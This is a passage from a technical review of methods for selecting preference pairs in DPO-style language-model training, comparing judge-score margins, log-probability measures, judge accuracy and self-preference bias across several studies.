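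The paper cites this speed-up to justify selecting pairs with high alignment potential, but M₁ and M_AP can rank pairs in opposite ways. In the invented example, the pair A and C has the highest M₁. The pair C and D has the second highest M₁ but the lowest M_AP of all six pairs. The theorem assumes a perfect judge, and under that assumption it supports training on the pairs where the judge and the model conflict most sharply, as CRPO does. The argument for M_AP is that real judges make mistakes. The theorem also assumes that training on one pair leaves the parameters of all other answers unchanged, whereas the answers of a real language model share parameters.

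### Distance-calibrated reward margin

Huang and Goyal (2025), in *DCRM*, also look for a wide judge margin and a small difference on the model's side, but for another reason. They argue that two answers usually differ in many ways that have nothing to do with quality, such as tone or layout, and that a model trained on the pair learns those differences too. In an early experiment, they always used Gemma's answers as the chosen ones and Mistral's as the rejected ones. The trained model began to write more emojis, and its raw win rate fell. A good pair should therefore have a lot of relevant difference and little difference overall:

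$$\text{DCRM} = \frac{\sigma(\Delta_r) - 0.5}{e + p + 1}$$

The numerator grows with the judge margin and is zero when the two scores are equal. In the denominator, *e* is the edit distance, the number of token insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one answer into the other, and *p* is the absolute difference between the two sequence log-probabilities under the reference model. As with M_AP, it doesn't matter which answer the model prefers.

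Best-of-N² pairing selects the pair with the highest DCRM among all pairs of a prompt's *N* answers. *N* was 5 in most experiments, and raising it to 8 for one model added about a point. The method takes little more compute than best-against-worst selection, since generation already produces the log-probabilities when the policy writes the answers itself.

In the invented example, if all six pairs had the same edit distance, DCRM would pick B and C, as M_AP does, only if that distance was five tokens or fewer. Otherwise it would pick A and D. Real answers are much further apart. Among Llama-2-7B-Chat's own answers, pairs chosen by judge margin had an average edit distance of 427 and log-probability difference of 32. For Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, the averages were 434 and 120. Edit distance therefore makes up most of the denominator, and log-probability has little effect on the full formula's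 result.

Huang and Goyal trained three small models with DPO on pairs from three sources: the model's own answers, answers from Mistral-7B, and pairs with one answer from each of two other models. They also tried removing each distance from the formula. The table gives length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval, with GPT-4o-mini as judge:

| Model and source of answers | Judge margin only | DCRM | DCRM without log-probability | DCRM without edit distance |
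|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, own | 22.36 | 22.41 | 22.10 | 24.04 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, own | 22.80 | 24.77 | 24.58 | 24.19 |
| Gemma-2B, own | 27.03 | 28.08 | 26.73 | 28.20 |
| Llama-2-7B, Mistral | 15.49 | 17.42 | 16.86 | 17.13 |
| Llama-3.2-1B, Mistral | 19.43 | 21.73 | 21.08 | 21.00 |
| Gemma-2B, Mistral | 22.96 | 26.71 | 25.37 | 25.89 |
| Llama-2-7B, two models | 16.20 | 16.82 | 16.80 | 17.54 |
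| Llama-3.2-1B, two models | 21.72 | 24.53 | 23.43 | 23.16 |
| Gemma-2B, two models | 24.41 | 26.14 | 25.89 | 24.12 |

DCRM beat the judge margin in all nine rows, by 1.8 points on average. Huang and Goyal conclude that developers can often leave out log-probability to save computation. The loss from doing so is small, 0.6 points on average, but it occurs in every row.

The last column is the closest test of the view in this section, because without edit distance the formula favours a wide judge margin and a small log-probability difference. This version of the formula beat the judge margin in eight of nine rows, by 1.4 points on average. Unlike the experiments with M_AP, these experiments compare different pairs of answers to the same prompts.

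The advantage is less clear on other benchmarks. For Llama-2-7B's own answers, the judge margin scored 16.67 on Arena-Hard, full DCRM scored 16.07, and the version without edit distance scored 14.61. But on the same answers, full DCRM raised accuracy on school maths problems from 21.5% to 23.4%, about the level before preference training.

Choosing pairs with a small log-probability difference helps little unless the judge clearly prefers one response. When Huang and Goyal selected Llama-2-7B's pairs by the smallest log-probability difference alone, the win rate rose from 12.6% before training to 15.9%, compared with 22.4% when they selected by the judge margin. Pairs with such small differences probably include many near-duplicates.

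They also report a correlation of 0.59 between a dataset's average DCRM and the gain on AlpacaEval from training on it. The correlation was 0.43 for the judge margin alone and −0.55 for the log-probability difference alone. These figures are hard to interpret because the datasets also differ in where their answers came from. Pairs that combine answers from two models have large log-probability differences, and they may work less well simply because the policy would never produce such text.

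### Rules that keep the sign of the model margin

Two other methods also use a model's probabilities to find pairs the model can still learn from. But both rank pairs by the signed model margin, so a strong conflict raises a pair's priority.

*Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* says it targets boundary cases on which a model is uncertain. However, its rule keeps the roughly 10% of pairs with the lowest implicit-reward margins. The lowest margins are the most negative, so the rule first selects the pairs that the model most confidently ranks in the wrong order. The paper's theory excludes negative margins as undesirable, but its rule doesn't. Models trained on the selected pairs still beat models trained on all the data in more than two-thirds of cases.

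This success is surprising, because the BeeS experiments found that training on the most negative margins did severe damage. The results may differ because the margins came from different models. BeeS used a small model trained on the same labels, while the difficulty-based method uses a model that has already been through full preference training elsewhere. A negative margin from the BeeS model suggests that a label is inconsistent with the rest of the dataset, while one from the fully trained model may only mean that the model learned different standards from those used to label the dataset.

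In *Data-efficient Online Training for Direct Alignment in LLMs*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) select pairs while the policy is still training and writing new answers. They argue that a wide judge margin is of little value if the policy has already learned the preference. They score each pair by subtracting the chosen answer's sequence log-probability from the rejected answer's, and call the result preference perplexity. They reason that a higher score means a larger gradient, and therefore more to learn.

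The argument has a gap. Zhang and colleagues keep the reference model close to the policy, so the sigmoid weight in the DPO gradient is near one half for every pair. The size of a pair's update then depends mainly on the gradient of the log-probability difference, and a large difference does not necessarily have a large gradient. The score is better understood as a rule of thumb for finding the policy's current mistakes.

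In the paper's experiments, Llama-3-8B and two Qwen3 models were trained on 30% of the pairs in each of three rounds. Averaged over three runs, selecting by preference perplexity beat BeeS by 1.0 to 1.4 points on benchmarks with objective answers and by 1.3 to 2.2 points on open-ended tasks. A second version of the method estimates which groups of prompts are worth answering before the policy writes all the answers. It used less than a third of the computation of training on everything and gave similar results.

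If strong conflicts were mostly the judge's errors, a worse judge should have reduced this advantage. Zhang and colleagues repeated the open-ended tests with a weaker reward model, and the average lead over BeeS was 1.9 points, compared with 1.8 before. This is some evidence against penalising conflict as M_AP does, at least for answers the policy has just written. But they didn't test M_AP, or a version of their own score that ignores the sign, so we can't tell from this experiment which of the two ways of using the model margin is better.

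### Random pairs as a baseline

*Random Is Hard to Beat* (Lee et al., 2026) gives a reason to be careful with all such gains. It tests active preference learning, which uses the policy's probabilities to choose which pairs to send to a judge. The method picks prompts with high entropy, then the pairs with the widest implicit-reward margins in either direction. Across four models of up to 7 billion parameters and several judges, it had no consistent advantage over random pairs, and each round took about 20 times as long.

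Oh and colleagues suggest that the policy's own answers are already so informative that it learns well from any random sample of them. This could limit the benefit of other selection rules too, though they did not test M_AP, which penalises wide model margins and is applied after the judge's scores are known.

Their results also show that win rates can be misleading. With a weak judge, some models won more than 90% of comparisons with their starting point while their accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Huang and colleagues evaluated M_AP only by win rates, although their evaluator was not the reward model that had labelled the pairs.

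Active selection did make training more stable in one case. When Oh and colleagues trained Gemma-2B to avoid harmful answers, some runs with random pairs collapsed, and average accuracy fell by 9.6 points with one judge and 12.4 with another. With active selection, accuracy fell by at most 0.4 points, though win rates were no better.

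## How the choice of confidence measure changes the result

One method can select a pair that another rejects because they measure the model's confidence differently. CRPO compares sequence log-probabilities, M_AP compares per-token log-probabilities, and BeeS compares implicit rewards. For the same pair, the model's preference can conflict sharply with the judge's on one measure and agree mildly with it on another, especially when one answer is much longer.

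### Two answers of different lengths

All four candidates in the earlier example had 30 tokens. Suppose instead that a policy writes a short answer and a long answer to the same prompt:

| | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Number of tokens | 30 | 60 |
| Per-token log-probability | −0.80 | −0.60 |
| Sequence log-probability | −24 | −36 |
| Implicit reward after a trial run, β = 1 | +1.5 | +3.0 |

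The policy is about 160,000 (e¹²) times as likely to write the exact short answer as the exact long one. But the long answer's tokens are more predictable, with a typical probability of 0.55 compared with 0.45 for the short answer's. The two log-probability measures therefore rank the answers in opposite order. Neither is wrong, because sequence log-probability measures how likely the whole text is, while per-token log-probability measures how predictable its tokens are on average.

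The last row assumes that a trial run raised the log-probability of every token in both answers by 0.05. The long answer gets twice the implicit reward only because it has twice as many tokens. If the trial run had lowered every token's log-probability by 0.05, the rewards would be −1.5 for the short answer and −3.0 for the long one, so the short answer would score higher. Implicit reward magnifies the effect of training on long answers, whether that effect is positive or negative, so it doesn't inherently favor either length.

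A developer who skips the trial run has no implicit reward to use, so they have to choose between the two measures that disagree here.

### When the judge also favours length

Suppose the judge scores the long answer 0.7 and the short one 0.6, partly because it is biased toward long answers, so the long answer becomes the chosen one. The model margin is −12 when computed from sequence log-probability, and CRPO would treat the pair as a mistake for the policy to correct. But the margin is +0.20 with per-token log-probability, which means the policy already ranks the long answer higher, as the judge does.

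Sequence log-probability usually favours the shorter answer when the lengths differ a lot. If the judge usually favours the longer one, the two will conflict on most such pairs, whatever the quality of the answers. Selecting for conflict then yields many pairs with a long chosen answer and a short rejected one, which teach the policy to write more. Dropping these pairs instead offsets the judge's bias, but also loses long answers that deserved their scores. This problem affects CRPO less than it would a method for open-ended prompts, because translations of the same sentence tend to have similar lengths.

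Per-token log-probability carries the opposite risk, since it tends to favour long answers. The judge and the model may then agree on an answer only because it is long, and their agreement looks like independent support for the label.

AlpacaEval 2 reports win rates with and without a correction for length, so comparing them shows the effect of length. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* kept the 10% of UltraFeedback pairs with the lowest implicit-reward margins, which raised the raw win rate from 16.8% with all pairs to 19.5%. The gain disappeared after the correction, with a length-controlled win rate of 18.4% for both datasets.

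The paper also tested whether its rule merely picks long answers. It trained reward models on different tenths of Skywork, a dataset of 77,000 pairs, and measured their accuracy on RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models:

| Pairs kept | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Random | 71.9% |
| Longest answers | 73.0% |
| Lowest implicit-reward margins, divided by length | 74.2% |
| Lowest implicit-reward margins | 75.9% |
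| All pairs | 78.1% |

Picking the longest answers gave a little over a quarter of the rule's gain over random selection, so length explains some but not most of the gain. Dividing each answer's implicit reward by its length made the selection worse, perhaps because long answers contain more to learn from.

A simpler precaution is to limit the difference in length between the two answers before applying any measure. LLM-jp removes pairs in which one answer is more than 1.5 times as long as the other. This rule would have removed the pair in the example. The two log-probability measures rank answers of similar length in much the same way.

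### Wide or narrow gaps in log-probability

Diwan, Ergen and colleagues (2025), in *Clear Preferences Leave Traces*, select pairs without a judge. They compute the per-token log-probability of both answers under the reference model and keep the pair if the gap is wide enough:

$$\left|\frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)}{|y_w|} - \frac{\log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}{|y_l|}\right| \geq \delta$$

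It doesn't matter which answer the model favours. The pair in the example has a gap of 0.20 and would fail at every threshold they tested. They applied the rule to UltraFeedback, trained three models with DPO, and tested them on MT-Bench. The percentages in brackets show how many pairs each threshold kept:

| Model | All pairs | δ = 0.5 | δ = 1 | δ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 6.96 | 7.13 (70%) | 6.97 (48%) | 6.99 (21%) |
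| Llama-3-8B | 7.40 | – | 7.77 (57%) | 7.80 (31%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 7.74 | – | 7.88 (57%) | 7.85 (48%) |

Selection helped Llama-3-8B most, and the largest gains were in programming, mathematics and reasoning. But Diwan and colleagues compared the selected pairs only with the full dataset, not with a random subset of the same size. A smaller dataset can give better results even when its pairs are chosen at random. In the difficulty-based study, a random tenth of Skywork gave a length-controlled win rate of 19.6%, compared with 18.1% for the full dataset.

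Short answers may also account for many of the widest gaps. An average over three tokens can vary much more than an average over three hundred, so dividing by length doesn't fully remove the effect of length.

M_AP uses the same measure and also ignores its sign, but it favours narrow gaps, so the choice of measure can't explain why the two methods disagree. A more likely explanation is that M_AP also uses the judge margin. Diwan and colleagues found that UltraFeedback pairs with wider log-probability gaps tended to have wider gaps between their GPT-4 scores. A wide log-probability gap is therefore a useful sign that one answer is clearly better when the judge's scores aren't available, but the gap adds little information about quality once the judge margin is known. A wide gap may then mean that the policy has already learned the preference.

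The source of the answers probably matters too. UltraFeedback contains answers from many models, and these answers can differ greatly in both quality and probability. The main experiments with M_AP used answers sampled from the model being trained, where a wide gap in probability may be a weaker sign of a difference in quality.

### Easy or difficult pairs by implicit reward

A second contradiction concerns the pairs with the lowest implicit reward margins. The difficulty-based method keeps these pairs, while *Principled Data Selection for Alignment* (Gao, Li and colleagues, 2025) drops them. It argues that some pairs are too difficult for a model and that training on them makes the model worse.

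The first measure of difficulty was the training step after which a model's implicit-reward margin on a held-out pair stays above 0.4. The order in which models learned 300 test pairs was similar across 40 training runs with four different models. Tracking every pair this way takes a lot of compute, so validation loss is used instead. This involves splitting the dataset in half, training a model with DPO on one half, and computing its DPO loss on each pair in the other. The process is repeated with different splits to get an average of three values for each pair. The two measures of difficulty had correlations of 0.92 to 0.93.

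DPO loss falls as the implicit-reward margin rises, so a low validation loss means a high margin. Selective DPO keeps the half of the dataset with the lowest loss and trains on it from easy to difficult. If both methods had computed the same margins, Selective DPO would discard every pair the difficulty-based method keeps.

The table compares the three rules on UltraFeedback. Each result is for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, and the last two rows compare it with the same model trained on all pairs:

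| | Diwan and colleagues | *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* | Gao and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measure | Per-token log-probability gap, ignoring its sign | Implicit-reward margin | Implicit-reward margin, through validation loss |
| Source of the measure | Policy before preference training | Separate model with full preference training | Copies of the policy trained on half of the dataset |
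| Pairs kept | Widest gaps | Lowest 10% | Highest 50% |
| Benchmark | MT-Bench | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled |
| All pairs | 7.40 | 18.4% | 18.2% |
| Selected pairs | 7.80 | 18.4% | 24.9% |

Selective DPO had by far the larger gain on AlpacaEval 2. The gain was even larger for Mistral-7B, whose length-controlled win rate rose from 15.1% to 27.1%. The evidence for low-margin pairs on UltraFeedback is much weaker, since they beat a random tenth of the data by only 0.9 points. Their best result was 20.6% on Skywork, one point above random selection.

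Selective DPO favours longer responses, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge, and its raw win rates rose even more than its length-controlled ones. Mistral-7B also scored only 14.5% on school maths problems after Selective DPO, compared with 30.4% after ordinary DPO. Gao and colleagues attribute the lower score partly to removing difficult maths examples and partly to answers in the wrong format. Keeping 60% of the pairs instead of 50% raised the score to 28.6%.

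One of the baselines in the difficulty-based study was a version of Selective DPO, which did no better than random selection on length-controlled win rate for any of the four datasets. This is a poor test of Gao and colleagues' method because the baseline kept only 10% of the pairs. Gao and colleagues recommend keeping 50% for UltraFeedback and found that keeping too few limits a model to the simplest examples. The study also describes the baseline as using reward-model uncertainty, which Gao and colleagues do not use to select pairs.

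### Measure, data source or model size

Gao and colleagues themselves explain this by model size. They trained Qwen-2.5 models on a smaller dataset, adding pairs in order from easy to difficult, and estimated what share of the data gave the best result. It was 64% for the model with 3 billion parameters, 71% for 7 billion and 81% for 14 billion. Larger models could therefore use more of the difficult pairs, but even the largest did best when about the hardest fifth was left out.

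Model size can't explain the conflict with the difficulty-based study, which trained a policy of about the same size. That study also trained a reward model with only 2 billion parameters. If small models were the problem, difficult pairs should have harmed this one especially, but training it on low-margin pairs worked better than training it on random pairs for all four datasets. This is only indirect evidence about policies, because training a reward model is a different task.

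Both methods use implicit-reward margins, so the choice of measure doesn't explain this conflict either. The source of the margins may explain it, as with the similar conflict over BeeS. Gao and colleagues used models trained on the same dataset whose labels they checked, while the difficulty-based study used a model trained on other data.

Label quality may also matter. A low-margin pair is more likely to be useful in a carefully filtered dataset than in one with many errors. In the difficulty-based study, a reward model trained on 5% of SHP, a dataset of human preferences, reached only 62.8% accuracy, compared with 70.6% for one trained on 10%. The smaller subset still had about 19,000 pairs, so lack of data is unlikely to be the only reason. The pairs with the smallest margins may have been mostly noise, but the study didn't train on a random 5% for comparison.

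In *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two views. They estimated each pair's influence from how closely its gradient matched the average gradient on 3,000 validation pairs. They then split 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs into thirds by influence and continued training two small models on each third. The middle third worked best, while the lowest third made the models worse on held-out pairs and the highest third led to overfitting.

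Influence rose with the implicit-reward margin (correlation 0.67 for a 1-billion-parameter Llama model). If the same pattern holds for the margin, pairs at both extremes are poor choices, and a method can improve on the full dataset by removing either end. After several rounds of training on the same pairs, most margins are probably positive, so the middle of the distribution is above zero. That would explain why BeeS could find near-zero margins harmful.

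Zhang and colleagues also conclude that a pair can help one model and harm another, whereas Gao and colleagues found that different models learn pairs in a similar order. These findings are compatible if models mostly agree on which pairs are harder but differ in how hard a pair can be before it does damage. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, using a 3-billion-parameter model to select pairs for a 7-billion-parameter model helped, but less than using the larger model's own margins.

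Some of the dispute over "difficult" pairs is about the judge's scores rather than the model's log-probability. In *Are Easier or Harder Examples Better?*, Wibisono, Ismail and colleagues define difficulty by the judge margin and assume a perfect reward model. Training on pairs with wide margins worked better than training on pairs with narrow ones, particularly for small models, and the easiest 20% often matched or beat the full dataset. This supports choosing pairs with wide judge margins, but not necessarily wide model margins. When Gao and colleagues sorted pairs by validation loss, the judge margins of the easy, medium and difficult groups overlapped heavily, so a pair can be easy for the judge and difficult for the model.

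Whether a pair is useful can also depend on the training loss. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, trained Llama-3-8B with DPO on three sets of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs and got worse results as the judge margin narrowed. But pairs with narrow margins became useful when the model learned to imitate their chosen answers instead. An answer can be worth imitating even if comparing it with the rejected one teaches little. Studies that discard such pairs therefore show only that the pairs are bad for DPO.

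Two developers using the same measure may still need different cut-offs. Diwan and colleagues got the best result at a threshold of 0.5 for Mistral-7B and 2 for Llama-3-8B. *ξ-DPO* (2026) found a similar problem with a method that reduces the weight of pairs the policy already separates widely. It set the cut-off at the 95th percentile for a Llama dataset with mostly narrow gaps and at the 99.9th for a Mistral dataset with wider ones. Using the higher percentile on the Llama data made the model repeat itself. A percentile adapts to the scale of a new dataset better than a fixed number, but the choice of percentile still needs testing.

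Separating these explanations would require computing all three measures on one dataset and training the same policy on equal numbers of pairs with the highest and lowest values of each, which none of these studies did. On current evidence, the origin of the margins and the quality of the labels explain the conflict over implicit reward better than model size does. For a noisy dataset like UltraFeedback, dropping the pairs with the lowest implicit-reward margins has much stronger support than selecting them.

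### Matching token probabilities after checking the answer

For mathematics problems, a developer can check the final answer instead of using a judge's scores. This check gives all correct answers one score and all wrong answers another. If 8 of 16 samples are correct, the 64 possible pairs of a correct and a wrong answer all have the same score margin. *Probability-Consistent Preference Optimization for Enhanced LLM Reasoning* (Yang, Ren and colleagues, 2025) uses the policy's token probabilities to choose among such pairs.

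Their method, PCPO, takes each wrong answer and finds the eight correct ones with the smallest edit distance from it. It then aligns the tokens that the two answers share and compares the probabilities that the policy gives to each shared token in its two contexts:

$$c_t = \exp\big(-\left|\log P_w(t) - \log P_l(t)\right|\big), \qquad s = \frac{1}{|y_l|}\sum_t c_t$$

Here *P_w(t)* is the token's probability in the correct answer, *P_l(t)* is its probability in the wrong one, and *c_t* is the smaller probability divided by the larger. A token with a probability of 0.9 in one answer and 0.45 in the other gets 0.5, and a token with equal probabilities gets 1. PCPO adds these values, divides by the length of the wrong answer, and picks the correct answer with the highest score. The score doesn't show which answer the model prefers, so PCPO doesn't select for or against disagreement pairs.

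One example is a problem about the cost of some DVDs after a discount. Two correct answers and two wrong ones follow two different templates, and both wrong answers calculate the discount as 45 dollars instead of 39.60. Pairs with the same template score about 0.79, while mixed pairs score 0.53 and 0.56. PCPO therefore selects pairs that differ mainly in the mistake. This is meant to stop the model from learning irrelevant differences in style, as in DCRM, which also favours similar answers.

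To test the selected pairs separately from PCPO's own loss, Yang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct with ordinary DPO for two rounds. The table gives the percentage of problems solved on the first attempt:

| Selection of pairs | GSM8K | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | AMC23 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 71.3 | 30.8 | 8.1 | 10.0 |
| Correct against wrong answers | 81.7 | 30.0 | 7.4 | 0.0 |
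| Most against least common answers | 81.3 | 31.6 | 7.0 | 5.0 |
| PCPO | 81.9 | 31.8 | 9.3 | 7.5 |

PCPO scored highest of the three selection rules on every benchmark, but most of its leads were tiny. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, it led by 0.2 points, while preference training with any of the three rules added at least 10 points. AMC23 has only 40 problems, and PCPO's lead over the second-best rule there was one problem. The benefit was sometimes larger with other losses. With IPO, PCPO's pairs raised the MATH-500 score after one round from 24.4% to 32.2%.

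It's also unclear how much the probabilities contribute. Only shared tokens add to the score, so answers with more text in common tend to score higher even if the probabilities are ignored. In half of the selected pairs, the correct answer was the one with the smallest edit distance from the wrong answer, and in another fifth it was the second closest. Yang and colleagues didn't compare PCPO with a rule that always takes the closest correct answer. Such a rule would avoid the probability calculations, which added about 15% to the computing time of each round.

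## When they disagree, is the judge or the model wrong?

PCPO can compare a solution with a known answer. Without one, either the judge or the model could be wrong when they disagree. CRPO treats a disagreement as the model's mistake, while BeeS treats it as a sign of a bad label. The safer assumption depends on how often each signal picks the better answer and whether the two make the same mistakes.

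### Applying Bayes' rule

Suppose the judge picks the better of two answers 80% of the time, the model's log-probability picks it 60% of the time, and their errors are independent. Out of 100 pairs, both are right on 48, only the judge is right on 32, only the model is right on 12, and both are wrong on 8. The judge is therefore right on 32 of the 44 pairs where they disagree (73%), and both are right on 48 of the 56 pairs where they agree (86%).

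In general, if the judge's accuracy is *a* and the model's is *b*, the odds that the judge is the one who is right in a disagreement are

$$\frac{P(\text{judge right} \mid \text{disagreement})}{P(\text{model right} \mid \text{disagreement})} = \frac{a\,(1-b)}{(1-a)\,b}$$

BeeS combines its two probabilities by the same rule. When the two signals disagree, the more accurate one is always more likely to be right, but it is less reliable than usual. In the example, the judge mislabels 20% of all pairs and 27% of the pairs on which it disagrees with the model. Dropping those pairs would reduce the error rate to 14% but remove nearly half the data. When GPT-4 checked the pairs selected by M₊ and M_AP, it contradicted more labels where the conflict was stronger, which fits this pattern.

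A weaker judge has a much smaller advantage. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (Afzali, Jeon and Brbić, 2026) reports accuracies for two kinds of small annotator, with 125 million and 500 million parameters. Models that scored answers through an added output layer agreed with human labels on 65% of pairs on average. Models trained with supervised fine-tuning and DPO, which ranked answers by their probability, agreed on only 55%. If a judge and a policy had these accuracies and independent errors, the judge would be right in 60% of their disagreements.

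If the model's log-probability ranks answers no better than chance, its disagreement with the judge is no evidence that the judge is wrong. Log-probability may do little better than chance on many tasks, since Zenn and Geiping found that its correlations with correctness centred near zero among answers to the same prompt. The average correlation was positive on competition maths problems, so a disagreement there is better evidence that the judge has made a mistake.

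Independence matters as much as accuracy. The next table keeps the accuracies at 80% and 60% but varies the correlation between the judge's errors and the model's:

| Correlation of errors | Pairs in disagreement | Judge right when they disagree | Judge right when they agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 | 52% | 69% | 92% |
| 0 | 44% | 73% | 86% |
| 0.2 | 36% | 78% | 81% |
| 0.4 | 28% | 85% | 78% |

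When the judge and the model tend to mislabel the same pairs, the judge's label is more reliable where they disagree and less reliable where they agree. The model rarely disagrees with the judge's mistakes, so most disagreements come from additional mistakes by the model. If the correlation between their errors is above about 0.27, the labels on pairs where they agree are less accurate than the judge's labels overall, so dropping the disagreements makes the dataset worse.

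The errors of the judge and the model can also be negatively correlated. For example, the judge may overrate long answers while the model's sequence log-probability favours short ones. When the two agree despite these opposite biases, their agreement is unusually good evidence that the preferred answer is better.

### How well judges rank answers to the same prompt

An accuracy of 80% is optimistic for some judges. In *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, Landesberg (2026) tested GPT-5 as a judge on 5,000 prompts from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots. Each prompt had four answers from Llama models, three of them from the same 70-billion-parameter model. GPT-5 scored every answer from 0 to 100, and Landesberg compared these scores with reference scores that came with the data.

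The correlation with the reference scores was 0.47 across all answers, but only 0.27 among answers to the same prompt. As with log-probability, the overall figure is higher because some prompts get better answers than others, and a judge can recognise this without being able to rank the answers to any one prompt. About three-quarters of the variation in GPT-5's scores was between prompts, while preference pairs depend on the rest, which is the variation among answers to the same prompt.

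GPT-5 picked the best of four answers 31.6% of the time, compared with 25% by chance. Its choices captured 21.0% of the improvement that perfect choices would have brought over random ones. One reason it did not do better is that it used only about 20 different scores, so 67% of pairs were tied. When neither GPT-5 nor the reference had a tie, they agreed on the better answer 67.6% of the time. A judge with that accuracy would be right in only 58% of its disagreements with a model that is right 60% of the time.

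The results depend heavily on the judge. In a smaller test on 500 prompts, the correlation within prompts ranged from 0.23 for Llama-3.3-70B to 0.70 for GPT-5.2, and the share of the possible improvement ranged from 18.6% to 69.4%. The results also depend on the pair. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each prompt, GPT-5 ranked it correctly against the others 98.2% of the time. Labels are therefore fairly reliable for pairs with an obviously bad answer, but a method that seeks rejected answers to which the policy assigns high probability may produce closer, less certain comparisons.

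Showing the judge both answers at once can recover some of the information lost in separate scores. On 7,000 pairs, direct comparison reduced GPT-5's ties from 59.8% to 3.9% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21.1% to 61.2%. The set included 500 easy pairs, which raised both shares. GPT-5 could often tell apart answers it had scored equally. When the reference preferred one answer in such a pair, direct comparison nearly always chose between them and was right 78.5% of the time.

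The advantage disappeared in a stricter test that compared all six pairs from each set of four answers. The share fell from 26.2% with separate scores to 12.3% with comparisons for GPT-4.1-mini, and from 79.8% to 68.6% for GPT-5. These tests had only 100 and 40 prompts. GPT-5's 79.8% is also far from its 21.0% in the main test, so neither figure can be a general estimate of its ability.

Landesberg's test is the most relevant to on-policy data, but it is also the smallest. Landesberg sampled four new answers from one model for each of 24 prompts, had GPT-4.1-mini score them, and used GPT-5.2's scores as the reference. The overall correlation was 0.70, but choosing the answer GPT-4.1-mini scored highest captured only 2.2% of the possible improvement. The exact figure means little with so few prompts, but the result suggests that a judge's accuracy on answers from different models may not carry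 over to several answers from one policy.

### Judges that favour probable text

A judge that is a language model may give higher scores to text that it assigns high probability. If the policy also assigns that text high probability, their errors will coincide. Studies of this effect usually measure perplexity, which is *e* raised to the power of minus the per-token log-probability, so more probable text has lower perplexity.

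In *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Wataoka, Takahashi and Ri (2024) compared language models' verdicts with people's on Chatbot Arena data. Most of the models chose low-perplexity answers more readily than people did, whether or not the models had written those answers. Wataoka and colleagues concluded that judges favour their own text largely because it is familiar. They couldn't obtain perplexities for GPT-4, which had the strongest preference for its own answers, so the evidence for this explanation comes from weaker models.

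Later work supports part of this explanation. *Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) used judges from four open-model families (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge rated its own answers, but answers from each family still received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from that family's judge than from the other three. The typical token in a same-family answer was also about twice as probable to the judge. Adjusting for this difference in probability reduced the estimated same-family effect by 61%. Awuni and colleagues warn that this doesn't mean probability causes 61% of the effect, since something else could make an answer both more probable and more appealing.

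Perplexity explains only part of judges' bias. In a test that compared English answers with Chinese ones, Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness or Fluency?*, found correlations of only about −0.3 to −0.4 between a judge's preference and the difference in log perplexity. The judge still preferred English when perplexity was equal. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) reports that even among the quarter of answers with the lowest perplexity for each judge, judges favoured their own, clearly on programming tasks (a ratio of 1.48, where 1 means no bias) but barely on health questions (1.03).

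In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026), ten models each chose 20 story elements from a fixed list of 200, so the wording was not their own, and then rated one another's selections. The models no longer favoured their own choices once the analysis controlled for the quality of the selections and the strictness of the judges, and left out two judges that gave almost everything similar scores. We would expect this if self-preference comes from familiar wording, though the experiment didn't measure probability. Calling a selection the judge's own also raised its score, regardless of who had made it, so developers should not tell a judge which model wrote an answer.

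For pair selection, the main danger is a fluent mistake that the judge scores highly and the policy finds probable. BeeS would treat this agreement as support for the wrong label. CRPO would make the mistake its chosen answer, but would skip the prompt unless another candidate was at least about as probable. Skipping the prompt avoids reinforcing the error but doesn't correct it. Disagreement is less worrying when the judge shares the policy's bias toward probable answers, because the judge has preferred the less probable answer despite that bias. A developer who uses agreement to check labels should choose a judge from a different family than the policy. A related judge does less harm when the developer is looking for disagreements, but some of the policy's mistakes will be missed.

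### Improbable answers with high scores

A judge can also overrate an unusual answer because its training data contained too few answers like it. *Sail into the Headwind* (Rashidinejad and Tian, 2024) describes two ways preference training goes wrong when data is sparse. In Type I reward hacking, a poor answer that is rare in the data looks good by chance, and the policy learns to give it. In Type II, the policy learns to avoid a good answer that is rare in the data and looks bad by chance.

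Both follow from the randomness of preference labels. If two answers' true rewards differ by 1, the worse one still wins 27% of comparisons, so a single comparison may not show which answer is better, though a thousand almost certainly would.

Rashidinejad and Tian prove that this can do lasting damage even in a problem with only three possible answers. In their Type I example, more than half of the data covers the best answer, yet one unlucky label on a rare, poor answer is enough. DPO and SimPO have at least a 10% chance of producing a policy whose average reward is more than 0.15 below the best achievable, on a scale from 0 to 1. In the Type II example, the starting policy is already the best available, and training has at least a 10% chance of making it worse by more than 0.1. The reference model does not prevent either failure, because a policy can stay close to it and still learn from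 the bad label.

Selecting the highest-scoring answer makes Type I errors more likely. Suppose that common and rare answers have the same average quality, with a standard deviation of 1 in both groups, and that the judge's error has a standard deviation of 1 for common answers and 2 for rare ones. About 1.7% of common answers will score more than 3 points above average, compared with 9% of rare ones. The expected quality of a common answer that scores exactly 3 points above average is 1.5 points above average. For a rare answer with the same score, it is only 0.6 points above, because most of the high score comes from the judge's error.

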